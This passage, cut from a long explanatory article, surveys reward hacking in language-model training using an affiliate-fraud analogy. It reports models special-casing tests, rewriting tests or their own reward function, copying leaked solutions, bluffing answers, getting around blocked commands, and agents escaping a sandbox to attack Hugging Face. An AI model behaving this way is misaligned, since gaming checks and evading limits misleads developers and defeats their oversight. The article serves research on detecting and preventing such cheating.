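With the weak grader, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. This grader had agreed with the panel on five out of six medical criteria, but by the end it was giving most of its new credit for things the panel could not find in the response. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, the policy trained with the weak grader reached its best score, 0.293, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With the strong grader, the score was still rising at the end, when it reached 0.316.

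The weak grader's reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so it gave no sign of when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a better stopping signal in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collected its responses and measured how much less likely the policy was to write them without the rubric. In each run, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

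Many of the wrong credits went to responses that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. In other cases, the grader credited a claim that the response never made, or accepted something that was only on the right general topic. The strong grader made about one seventh as many of these errors, but in almost the same proportions.

A better grader solved only part of the problem. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from the policy trained with the strong grader with responses from the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

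The balance of the rubrics may explain this. About 90 per cent of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, and less than 9 per cent depended on its being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble. During training, the policy met more of the criteria for including something and slightly fewer of those for being correct or leaving something out, and its responses became longer and contained more false claims. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test it by changing the weights. But eBay had a similar problem with paid bids. Visitors from reward sites really did place bids, so a more accurate count would not have helped eBay.

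The panel is also made of language models, which may share the graders' blind spots. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar mistakes that their combined votes were worth only about two independent ones. Still, the panel agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training only once, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences, but it is very unlikely to explain a rise from 39 to 65 per cent.

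Other researchers are looking for ways to make rubrics safer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at every training step so that the policy cannot rely on a fixed template. That may stop some tricks, but it cannot penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for studying how policies come to exploit biases planted in a grader. Gupta and Joshi describe one experiment in which policies exploited six of eight planted biases, after between 68 and 478 steps. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) tries to predict which of a grader's weaknesses a policy will exploit, so that developers can reject a bad grader before training.

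### An agent that overwhelmed its judge

A language model used as a grader has to read text that the policy wrote, and that text can affect how the grader behaves. Card payments do not have this weakness. Gupta and Joshi report that some models approve a response consisting of a single colon. In one training run against a model with this kind of weakness, 94 per cent of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" with no answer.

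*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues at Meta, 2026) simulates a smartphone with e-mail, calendar, shopping and other apps, in which AI agents carry out errands for a user. A checker compares each action that changes something with the correct action. It applies exact rules to details that have one right value, such as which e-mail the agent answered, and uses a language model to judge whether the wording of a message matches the expected text.

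The researchers then used this checker as the reward to train an agent. In the search tasks, the agent had to find a fact in the apps and send it to the user, so the only action to check was one message. The agent learned to fill that message with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to mark wrong answers as correct. The researchers added a general check on the style of messages, which prevented this in later experiments.

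They also compared the combined checker with a language model working alone, using 450 attempts that people had labelled by hand. Only 53 per cent of the attempts that the language model accepted had succeeded, compared with 99 per cent for the combined checker. The exact rules helped even though they didn't cover the whole task, because they left the language model much less to decide. However, the test measured ordinary mistakes, and training will push a policy towards exploiting unusual ones.

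### DeepSeek's switch

DeepSeek made the choice closest to the merchants' switch from clicks to sales. It used fixed rules rather than learned reward models for mathematics, programming and logic. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company had observed learned reward models to be vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. Commission Junction had similarly wanted to save money when it gave up paid clicks.

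Gupta and Joshi cite a direct comparison that supports the first reason. When researchers trained a policy against a language model fine-tuned as a judge, the reward stopped tracking true accuracy at about step 450. This did not happen with a rule-based checker, but the policy ended up less accurate than it could have been because the rules rejected some correct answers. In mathematics, at least 99 per cent of the answers that such rules accept are correct, but the rules reject 7 to 14 per cent of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42 to 65 per cent of correct answers, often because the answer is in a different form. A rejected correct answer is like a purchase that the affiliate network fails to record, which discourages honest work but gives nobody a way to cheat.

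DeepSeek still used reward models for everyday questions, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's final training stage, because it found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking. It also tried to reduce the reward model's bias towards long answers by choosing pairs in which the better and worse responses were of similar length.

During this stage, the model's score on ArenaHard, a test of everyday helpfulness, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. The gain on ArenaHard is hard to interpret because a language model grades the test, and DeepSeek had used its prompt format to collect the preferences that trained the reward model. The training reward and the test may therefore have favoured the same features, as with OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update.

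### Tasks that still need a judge

DeepSeek says it is hard to build a reliable reward for writing. The same is true of editing, role play and much everyday advice, where very different responses can be equally good. Medicine and open-ended science are mixed cases. A program can compare a drug dose with a reference, but somebody has to judge whether the answer is complete, relevant and safe for the person who asked.

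Even in mathematics, someone must judge whether a formal statement means the same as the original problem, because a proof checker can confirm only that a proof establishes the formal statement. In software, tests may exist but take too long to run. DeepSeek says it did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering for this reason, and R1 improved little on the company's previous model in that area.

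A developer without a verifier is in the same position as Rolling Stone, which wanted loyal readers but had no obvious sale to pay for. For tasks without a reliable reward signal, DeepSeek had people help create example responses for the model to imitate, and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

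## What does "costly to fake" mean for a model that spends no money?

Faking a sale usually costs an affiliate money, but a model in training spends nothing on a response, honest or not. Cheats are limited by their rarity instead, because training can reinforce only what the model already writes sometimes. For a model, then, a reward is "costly to fake" when cheats are much rarer than honest successes. That depends on the task as well as the verifier, since the same cheat can go from a negligible share of rewarded responses to most of them when a problem is hard enough that honest successes are rare.

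### How rarity acts as a price

Developers often penalise the policy for drifting from the model it started as. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ before training, $\pi(y)$ its probability afterwards and $r(y)$ its reward. Training then maximises the average reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence between the two policies:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

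The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation includes a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint, and then sets the derivative for each response to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

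Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every response, solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution. It also has a Bayesian reading, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) sets out: the starting model is the prior belief, and the reward is the evidence that updates it.

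Dividing the formula for a cheat by the formula for an honest success removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{cheat})}{\pi^*(\text{honest})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{cheat})}{\pi_0(\text{honest})} \times e^{(r_{\text{cheat}} - r_{\text{honest}})/\beta}$$

If a verifier gives both responses a reward of 1, the last factor is 1 and the ratio does not change. Training makes both responses more common and failures less common, but it does not favour one response over the other. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes training at this optimum as a filter.

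An example with invented numbers shows how much the starting ratio matters. Suppose a cheat has a starting probability of 0.0001 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The model succeeds honestly with probability 0.3 on the easy task and 0.000001 on the hard task. Failures get no reward.

| Task and grader | Honest before | Cheat before | Honest after | Cheat after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, verifier gives both 1 | 30% | 0.01% | 99.96% | 0.03% |
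| Hard, verifier gives both 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.7% | 68% |
| Easy, reward model gives the cheat 1 point more | 30% | 0.01% | 12% | 88% |

On the easy task with a verifier, the cheat stays 3,000 times rarer than honest success. On the hard task it is 100 times more common than honest success, although the verifier and the cheat are the same. With the reward model on the easy task, the extra point multiplies the cheat's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, making the cheat about 7 times as common as honest success.

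The cheat overtakes honest success when

$$r_{\text{cheat}} - r_{\text{honest}} > \beta \log\frac{\pi_0(\text{honest})}{\pi_0(\text{cheat})}$$

The right side is the equivalent of what a fake costs an affiliate. It is 0.8 points of reward on the easy task and −0.46 on the hard task, so on the hard task the cheat would lead even if the grader scored it 0.4 points lower. This is a good argument for DeepSeek's switch to verifiers, since a verifier that scores every accepted response equally leaves no gap for the exponential to magnify. But the switch doesn't change the starting ratio, which may be the larger problem on hard tasks.

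### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the best possible policy under the penalty, but training may not reach it. Many developers use a weak penalty or none. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when $\beta$ is small, a model tends to collapse onto a few accepted answers, because repeating one answer is easier to learn than keeping them all in proportion. If the remaining answers are all cheats, the model loses the honest answers that the formula would have kept.

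The formula also counts responses that training may never sample. A run that draws 512 responses per step, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, would produce a response with probability 0.0001 about once every 20 steps, and one with probability 0.000001 about once every 2,000 steps.

*Which Loopholes Get Found* tests how much this matters. The researchers trained a small model against language-model judges that sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a lone "{". Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses used any of the study's 14 tricks, and no trick took hold within 300 steps when the model had not first been trained on examples containing them. So the researchers added such examples to earlier training to make the tricks more common. They then multiplied how often the model wrote each trick by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where a trick took hold, the first to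 do so had the highest product. Ranking the tricks by acceptance rate alone identified that trick in only 6 of those runs.

Tricks took hold only on hard problems, which the original model solved about one time in six, and not on easy ones, which it solved three times in four. These runs had no drift penalty, so the result does not depend on the formula above. GRPO produces a similar effect because it gives a reward more weight when few other responses in the group earn one, and a cheat on a hard problem is often the only response rewarded. In a group of 16, a single rewarded response has an advantage of about 3.9, while 12 rewarded responses have an advantage of about 0.6 each.

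A cheat's starting probability can also rise by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle in two program files, one for the answer and one for the test. A model could solve the puzzle or edit a file so that the test passed. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to cheat. They then repeated the experiment with the resistant models, but first trained them to imitate about 15,600 worked examples by a stronger model, which had cheated in 1.2 per cent of them. Several of the resistant models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning.

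Still, the starting rate is only a rough guide to when cheating takes over. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 training runs on programming problems and found that a model that cheated more at the start did not always reach a majority of cheating responses sooner. The learning rate, the order of the problems and luck also mattered. Putting easy problems before hard ones made cheating worse, as did drawing more responses per problem.

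The formula's largest idealisation is that it treats each task separately. In a real model, all tasks share parameters, so a reward on one task changes the responses to others. Li and colleagues measured this effect with a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, their verifier accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. Before training, about 13 per cent of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. According to the formula, training should not change this share.

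When each problem had its own acceptable wrong answer, training reduced the share to 2.5 per cent. The other 63 problems rejected that answer, and each rejection made the model less likely to give it on any problem. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, there were no rejections to make it less likely. The average share ended at 16 per cent, but it varied so much between runs that the increase could be chance. With GRPO the increase was 66 percentage points, far too large to be chance. The pattern disappeared when the researchers gave every problem its own copy of the model.

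A trick that works on one problem may therefore be less dangerous than the formula suggests, and a trick that works on every problem may be more dangerous. This affects which of a verifier's faults to repair first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors, one of which stopped the verifier from accepting a wrong answer that it had accepted on every problem. This repair left the model 38 percentage points more accurate than the other did at one learning rate, and 8 points more accurate at a lower rate. The model had only about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers have not tested the idea on real language models.

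A stronger drift penalty would bring training closer to the formula, but it can also lower accuracy. When each problem had its own wrong answer, raising $\beta$ to 0.3 restored the original share of wrong answers and cut accuracy from 98 to 82 per cent.

### Can any stand-in reward be safe?

A developer might hope to avoid these calculations by finding a reward that leaves no room for cheating. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a reward exists. They call a true reward and its stand-in hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. With $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ as the average rewards of policy $\pi$ under each, that means some pair $\pi$ and $\pi'$ has

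$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and no improvement in one can make the other worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the stand-in reward counts only the attic, a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, but the owner prefers the latter, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the stand-in counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, provided that the robot has a fixed list of rooms to clean. The stand-in still ignores the kitchen, but whenever one list scores higher than another, it is at least as good for the owner.

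This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that always cleans only the attic with one that always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic half the time. The stand-in scores the first robot higher, 1 point to 0.5, but the owner would score the second higher, 1.5 points to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the robot can use any policy, including random ones, two rewards form an unhackable pair only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score, and so teaches nothing. A policy's average reward is the sum, over every action in every situation, of the reward for that action times how often the policy takes it. Two such sums that rank policies differently increase in different directions, so some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies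 that score almost perfectly on the stand-in are considered.

With a finite list of policies, by contrast, a useful unhackable stand-in exists unless the policies differ along only one line of behaviour. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added that exception as a small correction.

Language models sample their responses at random, so the discouraging result applies to them. A single cheat is enough to make a verifier hackable. A policy that always uses the cheat scores 1 with the verifier, though its true score is 0, while a policy that solves half the problems and fails the rest scores 0.5 on both measures. Commissions on sales are hackable too, because an affiliate who stuffs cookies can earn more than one who brings in a few new customers.

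But a hackable reward does not always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts pairs of policies that training would never come across. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way, so it does not matter that the dishwashing reward would undervalue this. They conclude that developers have to limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. The drift penalty limits optimisation, and the ratio formula shows how much it protects against a particular cheat.

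### Nobody has to fund the reward

A commission normally comes out of the customer's payment, so a cheat can't collect more than somebody has paid. A verifier's reward is only a number, so a program can give it to a million wrong answers without running out.

Accepting a wrong answer also triggers nothing like a chargeback. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training record alone cannot reveal such errors. Suppose a verifier accepts 100 responses. It gives the same rewards whether all of them are right or 40 are wrong, so the training runs and their records are identical, and no program that reads only the record can tell the two cases apart. Developers need outside information, such as a person's check of some accepted responses.

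The best reply is that some tests can't be passed without producing something valuable. A proof checker rewards only valid proofs, so the developer always gets a proof of something, much as a merchant always makes a real sale when an affiliate buys through its own link. The proof may not answer the intended question, but it is worth more than an order that brings in no money. Nordstrom paid commissions on such orders, so commissions weren't always funded by sales either. The two cases therefore differ in degree. A sale usually brings in payment, whereas a developer has to design a test that can't be passed without real work.

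### A fine deters, but training changes the model

A merchant who fines an affiliate makes cheating less profitable, but the affiliate still knows how to cheat and can start again when the merchant stops looking. Training changes the model's behaviour directly, so each rewarded cheat makes the next one more likely, even if nobody would call the model's cheating a decision.

Moya and colleagues show how cheating can reinforce itself during training. As cheats make up more of the rewarded responses, they contribute more to each update, which favours further growth, though other effects of the update can cancel this. Cheating can also spread to new tasks. Khalifa and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on the number puzzles also cheated on ordinary programming tests. An affiliate who gets away with faking orders at one shop may try another, but they have to decide to do it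 and put in some work each time.

However, the same mechanism helps a developer who can catch some of the cheats. Suppose a check detects a share $q$ of them and gives those a reward of zero. The average reward for cheating falls from 1 to $1 - q$, and the ratio of cheats to honest successes changes by a factor of

$$e^{-q/\beta}$$

At a $\beta$ of 0.1, catching one cheat in five cuts the ratio of cheats to honest successes by a factor of about seven. On the hard task, catching 46 per cent would make the two equally common. The model would no longer mostly cheat, but it would fail about 96 per cent of the time because honest success is still rare. By comparison, a merchant who could only refuse payment had to catch more than 97 per cent of the ten-cent fake clicks to make them unprofitable. A negative reward for detected cheats would strengthen the effect, as a fine does.

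Unlike a barred affiliate, the model also can't open a new account under another name. The nearest equivalent is a variant of the cheat that the check misses. That variant still earns its full reward while the detected version becomes rarer.

### Do stronger models cheat more?

Models differ in how likely they are to cheat at the start, and a more capable model may be better at finding a cheat. In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, cheating took over more completely in some larger models than in the small ones, although Llama 3.1 8B, one of the largest, never adopted it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that in its programming environment, visible cheating appeared only in models above a certain size, along with measurable signs that the model could predict what the grader would accept.

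But a more capable model also succeeds honestly more often, and the ratio of cheats to honest successes is what matters. Suppose an improved model writes the cheat with probability 0.01, up from 0.0001, and solves the hard problem with probability 0.3, up from 0.000001. It finds the cheat 100 times as often as before, but honest success is now 30 times as likely as the cheat, when previously the cheat was 100 times as likely as honest success.

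Some measurements support this reply. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how coding agents do on tests they can see and tests they can't. The gap was smaller for stronger models, but it never disappeared. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that larger models cheated less, but even the largest still cheated some of the time, even with a better reward.

However, developers give stronger models harder work. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models puzzles with deliberate opportunities to cheat, such as a hidden file containing the solution. Most models cheated more when the researchers made the puzzles harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers tested finished models and did no training, so the result concerns what a model does at the start of a training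 run, which is the quantity used in the formula. It suggests that each new generation of models will face the problem again on tasks near the limit of its ability.

### When the model can change the grader

So far the reward for each response has been fixed, so a cheat could exploit it but not change it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that can alter the process that produces the reward. An agent can do this by changing the reward function (the program that calculates the reward) or by falsifying the information that the program receives. The boat in *CoastRunners* did not tamper with its reward, because it won points from a badly written reward function without interfering with it.

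Their main example is a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. The user corrects it if the agent passes by. Two other squares switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between +1 and −1. An agent that maximises its total reward uses these squares to make both rewards positive, then collects everything. In another version, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera, so that the reward function counts diamonds that do not exist.

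Cookie stuffers did something close to this when they planted false records of referrals. But no affiliate in these cases could raise its own commission rate. With that power, a fake would no longer be held back by being rare. If a model could use a response to set its own reward to 10 while an honest success earned 1, then at a $\beta$ of 0.1 the odds of that response relative to an honest success would grow by a factor of $e^{90}$, or about $10^{39}$. A developer can prevent this by capping the reward at 1, but only if the model can't change the cap.

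Everitt and colleagues expect that isolating the grader will eventually fail, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most barriers. They look instead for designs that give the agent nothing to gain from tampering with the grader. In one such design, the agent judges every plan by its current reward function. A plan to rewrite the function then gets no extra reward, because the rewritten version isn't used to score the plan.

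As a side effect, that design can give the agent a reason to protect its current reward function, if it foresees that a different one would change its later actions. In the grid, this agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function will stay in place has no such reason. It neither avoids the user nor touches the special squares, and it ends up collecting diamonds. For this to work, the reward must depend only on the state of the grid, and the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions.

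The researchers suggest countering false pictures by basing the reward on the agent's own beliefs about where the diamonds are. An agent that has stuck a picture on its camera still needs accurate beliefs to plan, so the picture doesn't increase its reward. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent sometimes gets reliable evidence about the diamonds. Even if every assumption holds, these designs only remove the motive for tampering, and the developer still has to write a reward function that describes the task.

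There is some evidence that language models can learn to tamper. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in less than 1 per cent of attempts, and the series of tasks was artificial, but further training against gaming did not eliminate the tampering.

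Cheating on the number puzzles by Khalifa and colleagues took less preparation because the test was in a file that the model could edit. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, had imitated examples that included some cheating, and in nearly all its cheats it replaced the test with one that always passed. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen no such examples, kept the test but changed the target number to one it could reach. A developer could block both by keeping the test and the original puzzle where the model cannot write to them.

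## Have verified rewards stopped models from cheating?

Verified rewards have not stopped models from cheating. Some models trained on them have learned to exploit gaps in the verifier, and finished models still cheat when researchers test them. But how often they cheat varies widely. Cheating is hardest where the verifier requires a complete proof, and a few models released in late 2026 rarely cheated in one set of tests.

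NIST, the American standards agency, treats cheating in training and loopholes in later tests as separate problems. Rewarding a cheat in training makes the model more likely to cheat again, whereas a cheat in a test only distorts the score. Tests of a finished model can therefore show how it behaves, but not which reward caused that behavior.

Most of the cheats are of four kinds, and each resembles a case from affiliate marketing.

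| Cheat | What the model does | Affiliate counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Faked result | Produces something that passes the tests but doesn't work | A purchase with a stolen card |
| Borrowed answer | Hands in a solution that the grader or somebody else produced | Cookie stuffing |
| Claim without proof | Gives an answer that earns a reward unchecked | Nordstrom's blocked orders |
| True result for the wrong task | Produces something correct that the developer did not want | NextCard's customers with poor credit |

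Many verifiers leave room for at least one of these. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers took 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models). In each task, an AI agent types commands at a computer terminal. The researchers told three leading models to pass the verifiers without solving the tasks. The models could not see the verifiers' code, yet at least one model succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22 per cent. A language model decided which passes were cheats, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand. Because the models were told to cheat, the result does not show how often agents cheat unasked.

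### Faked results

A model can pass unit tests by special-casing them, which means writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The code seems to work until someone gives it other inputs, much as a stolen-card purchase looks valid until the cardholder disputes it.

The benchmark ImpossibleBench measures cheating with tests that contradict the written instructions. Code that follows the instructions fails these tests, so a model that passes must have cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) ran four recent models on 100 such tasks each: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The models cheated on 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks.

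Those rates are probably much higher than in ordinary work. The tests contradicted the instructions, so an honest agent had no way to pass, and a programmer might reasonably guess that the tests were right. On EvilGenie, another benchmark for cheating by coding agents, the same four models cheated at most 2 per cent of the time.

Models also fake results during training. Rogero reproduces excerpts of reasoning that OpenAI's models wrote in training. One contains a plan to report success without doing the work, because the tests only call the program and check what it returns. The excerpts show that models faked results, but not how often.

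### Borrowed answers

A cookie stuffer takes credit for a sale that would have happened anyway. A model does something similar when it finds the correct solution in the grader's files or on the internet and submits it. The solution is correct, so a verifier that checks only the solution can't detect the cheating.

To measure this, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni planted a folder in each of 89 terminal tasks, as if somebody had left it there by accident. The folder contained a reference solution and the tests that would grade the agent's work. Software recorded every time an agent opened one of these files, so nobody has to interpret the agent's behaviour, but the method misses every other kind of cheating.

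When the prompt gave no warning, five models opened the files in 23 to 48 per cent of attempts. Some of this was not clearly cheating. The researchers say a note in the folder told agents to stay out, but its text only explains what the files are for. An agent may also open a file without copying it. Claude Opus 5 read the tests in one task, said so in its final report and offered to start again without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, copied a reference solution straight into place even though the prompt had warned it not to exploit a leak.

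Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks. In attempts where the prompt contained a general warning, half of the first openings came in the first quarter of the attempt. Most agents therefore weren't opening them as a last resort, though some may have been looking through the folders before starting work.

Of the four models tested both with the planted files and on ImpossibleBench, GLM-5.2 opened the files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. A low rate of one kind of cheating is therefore weak evidence about other kinds.

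Looking up answers can also inflate the scores that developers use to compare models. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. According to Rogero, the reviewing model classified 63 per cent of the successful solutions as known answers that Claude had found rather than worked out itself.

Developers see the same behaviour in training. Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some of the commands its agents could use to reach GitHub, a code-sharing website where an agent might find the solution. Rogero reports that the agents then tried other commands to get around the block. Affiliates adapted in much the same way when merchants began to refuse repeated clicks from one address.

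The most serious case came in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

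### Asking models not to cheat

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to cheat. Roth and colleagues tested four such instructions, from a vague warning to a ban on reading the planted folder. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each model opened the files.

| Model | No instruction | Avoid any hack | Avoid an information leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
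|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

For four of the five models, a general warning roughly halved the cheating rate, and specific instructions nearly eliminated cheating. Gemini's rate rose after the general warning, but with fewer than 90 attempts in each condition, the rise could be due to chance. In one task, GLM-5.2 found a possible loophole in the explicit ban, reasoning that it covered reading the files but might not cover running them.

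Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a developer who knew about the folder could remove it. So developers are least likely to know enough in advance to write the instructions that worked best.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found a similar pattern in 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the prompt didn't mention cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. However, the rate rose in four models, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's own systems.

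METR, an organisation that evaluates leading AI models, had less success in 2025. In the results Rogero reproduces, 80 per cent of attempts involved cheating under the original prompt. The rate stayed at 80 per cent when METR added "Please do not cheat", and was 95 per cent when it asked the model to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. It was 70 per cent when METR asked the model not to reward hack, and also when it said the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. The round figures suggest about 20 attempts per prompt, in which case the differences between prompts may be due to chance, but no version came close to stopping the cheating.

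### Claims without proof

Some answers are much easier to check than others. A model can show that a program has a bug by giving an input that makes it fail, and anyone can run the program to confirm this. Tests can't prove that a program is correct, because the next input might fail. A developer who wants the model to identify correct programs as well as buggy ones therefore has to reward the answer "correct" without full proof, just as Nordstrom's software paid for orders without checking that any money had arrived.

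Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when such a reward teaches a model to bluff. Suppose the program has a bug. Answering "correct" is a bluff, and it always earns a reward of $b$. Answering "buggy" earns $r$ if the model's example of a failure works, which happens with probability $p$, and nothing otherwise. If $k$ of the $n$ responses in a group are bluffs, the average reward in the group is

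$$\frac{kb + (n-k)\,pr}{n}$$

Subtracting this average from the expected reward for each answer gives the advantages:

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr) \qquad A_{\text{honest}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b)$$

Training therefore favours honesty when $pr > b$. One model in the study found a working example 73.5 per cent of the time. If both answers earned a reward of 1, honesty would earn 0.735 on average and bluffing 1, so training would favour the bluff. For training to favour honesty, the reward for a working example must be more than 1.36 times the reward for saying "correct".

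A merchant who pays for both unconfirmed and confirmed leads has a similar problem. Le Pochat and colleagues found median rates of $2.00 for contact details and $2.95 for confirmed details. If one merchant let an affiliate choose between these rates, the affiliate would earn more by waiting for confirmation only if more than 68 per cent of customers confirmed.

The model also trains on programs that have no bugs, where "correct" is the right answer. Learning to say "correct" about those makes the model more likely to say it about every program. Bottman and Oblomkov add a term $\kappa$ for this pull, so that a training step increases honesty only when

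$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate $p$, weighted toward the programs that still get both answers. The pull is strong at first and weakens as the model settles on the right answer for the bug-free programs. For the programming tasks, $1 + \kappa$ started at about 2. With a reward that satisfied the simple rule but not this one, the model first learned to bluff, and its honesty recovered only later.

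The researchers tested the simple rule in seven settings, using small models on programming, logic and school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if the model answered honestly on 20 per cent or fewer of the problems where it could bluff. No run collapsed when $pr$ was greater than $b$, but most did when $pr$ was well below $b$.

Just below the threshold, models were more likely to stay honest with a real verifier than with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, even though the average reward was the same at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs, five of the models with the verifier ended at least 60 per cent honest, while all nine with the lottery collapsed. The verifier rewarded only examples or proofs that worked, so the models got better at producing them, and honesty earned more reward. In the runs that survived, this happened before bluffing had replaced the honest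 attempts.

A much larger reward for honesty isn't a complete solution, because it can lead models to report bugs that don't exist. When $pr$ was three times $b$, two programming models called only 45 and 52 per cent of bug-free programs correct, down from 80 and 74 per cent before training.

The collapsed models' internal activity still reflected the difference. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the internal activity of a model that solved logic problems, to predict which answer was right. In ten copies that later collapsed, the same classifier still ranked the two kinds of problem correctly 92 to 99 per cent of the time, which is why Bottman and Oblomkov call the behaviour bluffing.

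The best remedy was to reward only answers with valid proofs. The logic problems asked whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. The model could prove that it did with a chain of deductions, or that it didn't by listing everything that followed from the facts and showing that the conclusion was missing. With this reward, the models stayed 90 to 99.5 per cent honest throughout. Nordstrom could have fixed its problem in the same way, by paying commission only after charging the card. But a developer can do this only where either answer can be proved, and ordinary tests can never prove that a program is correct.

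### True results for the wrong task

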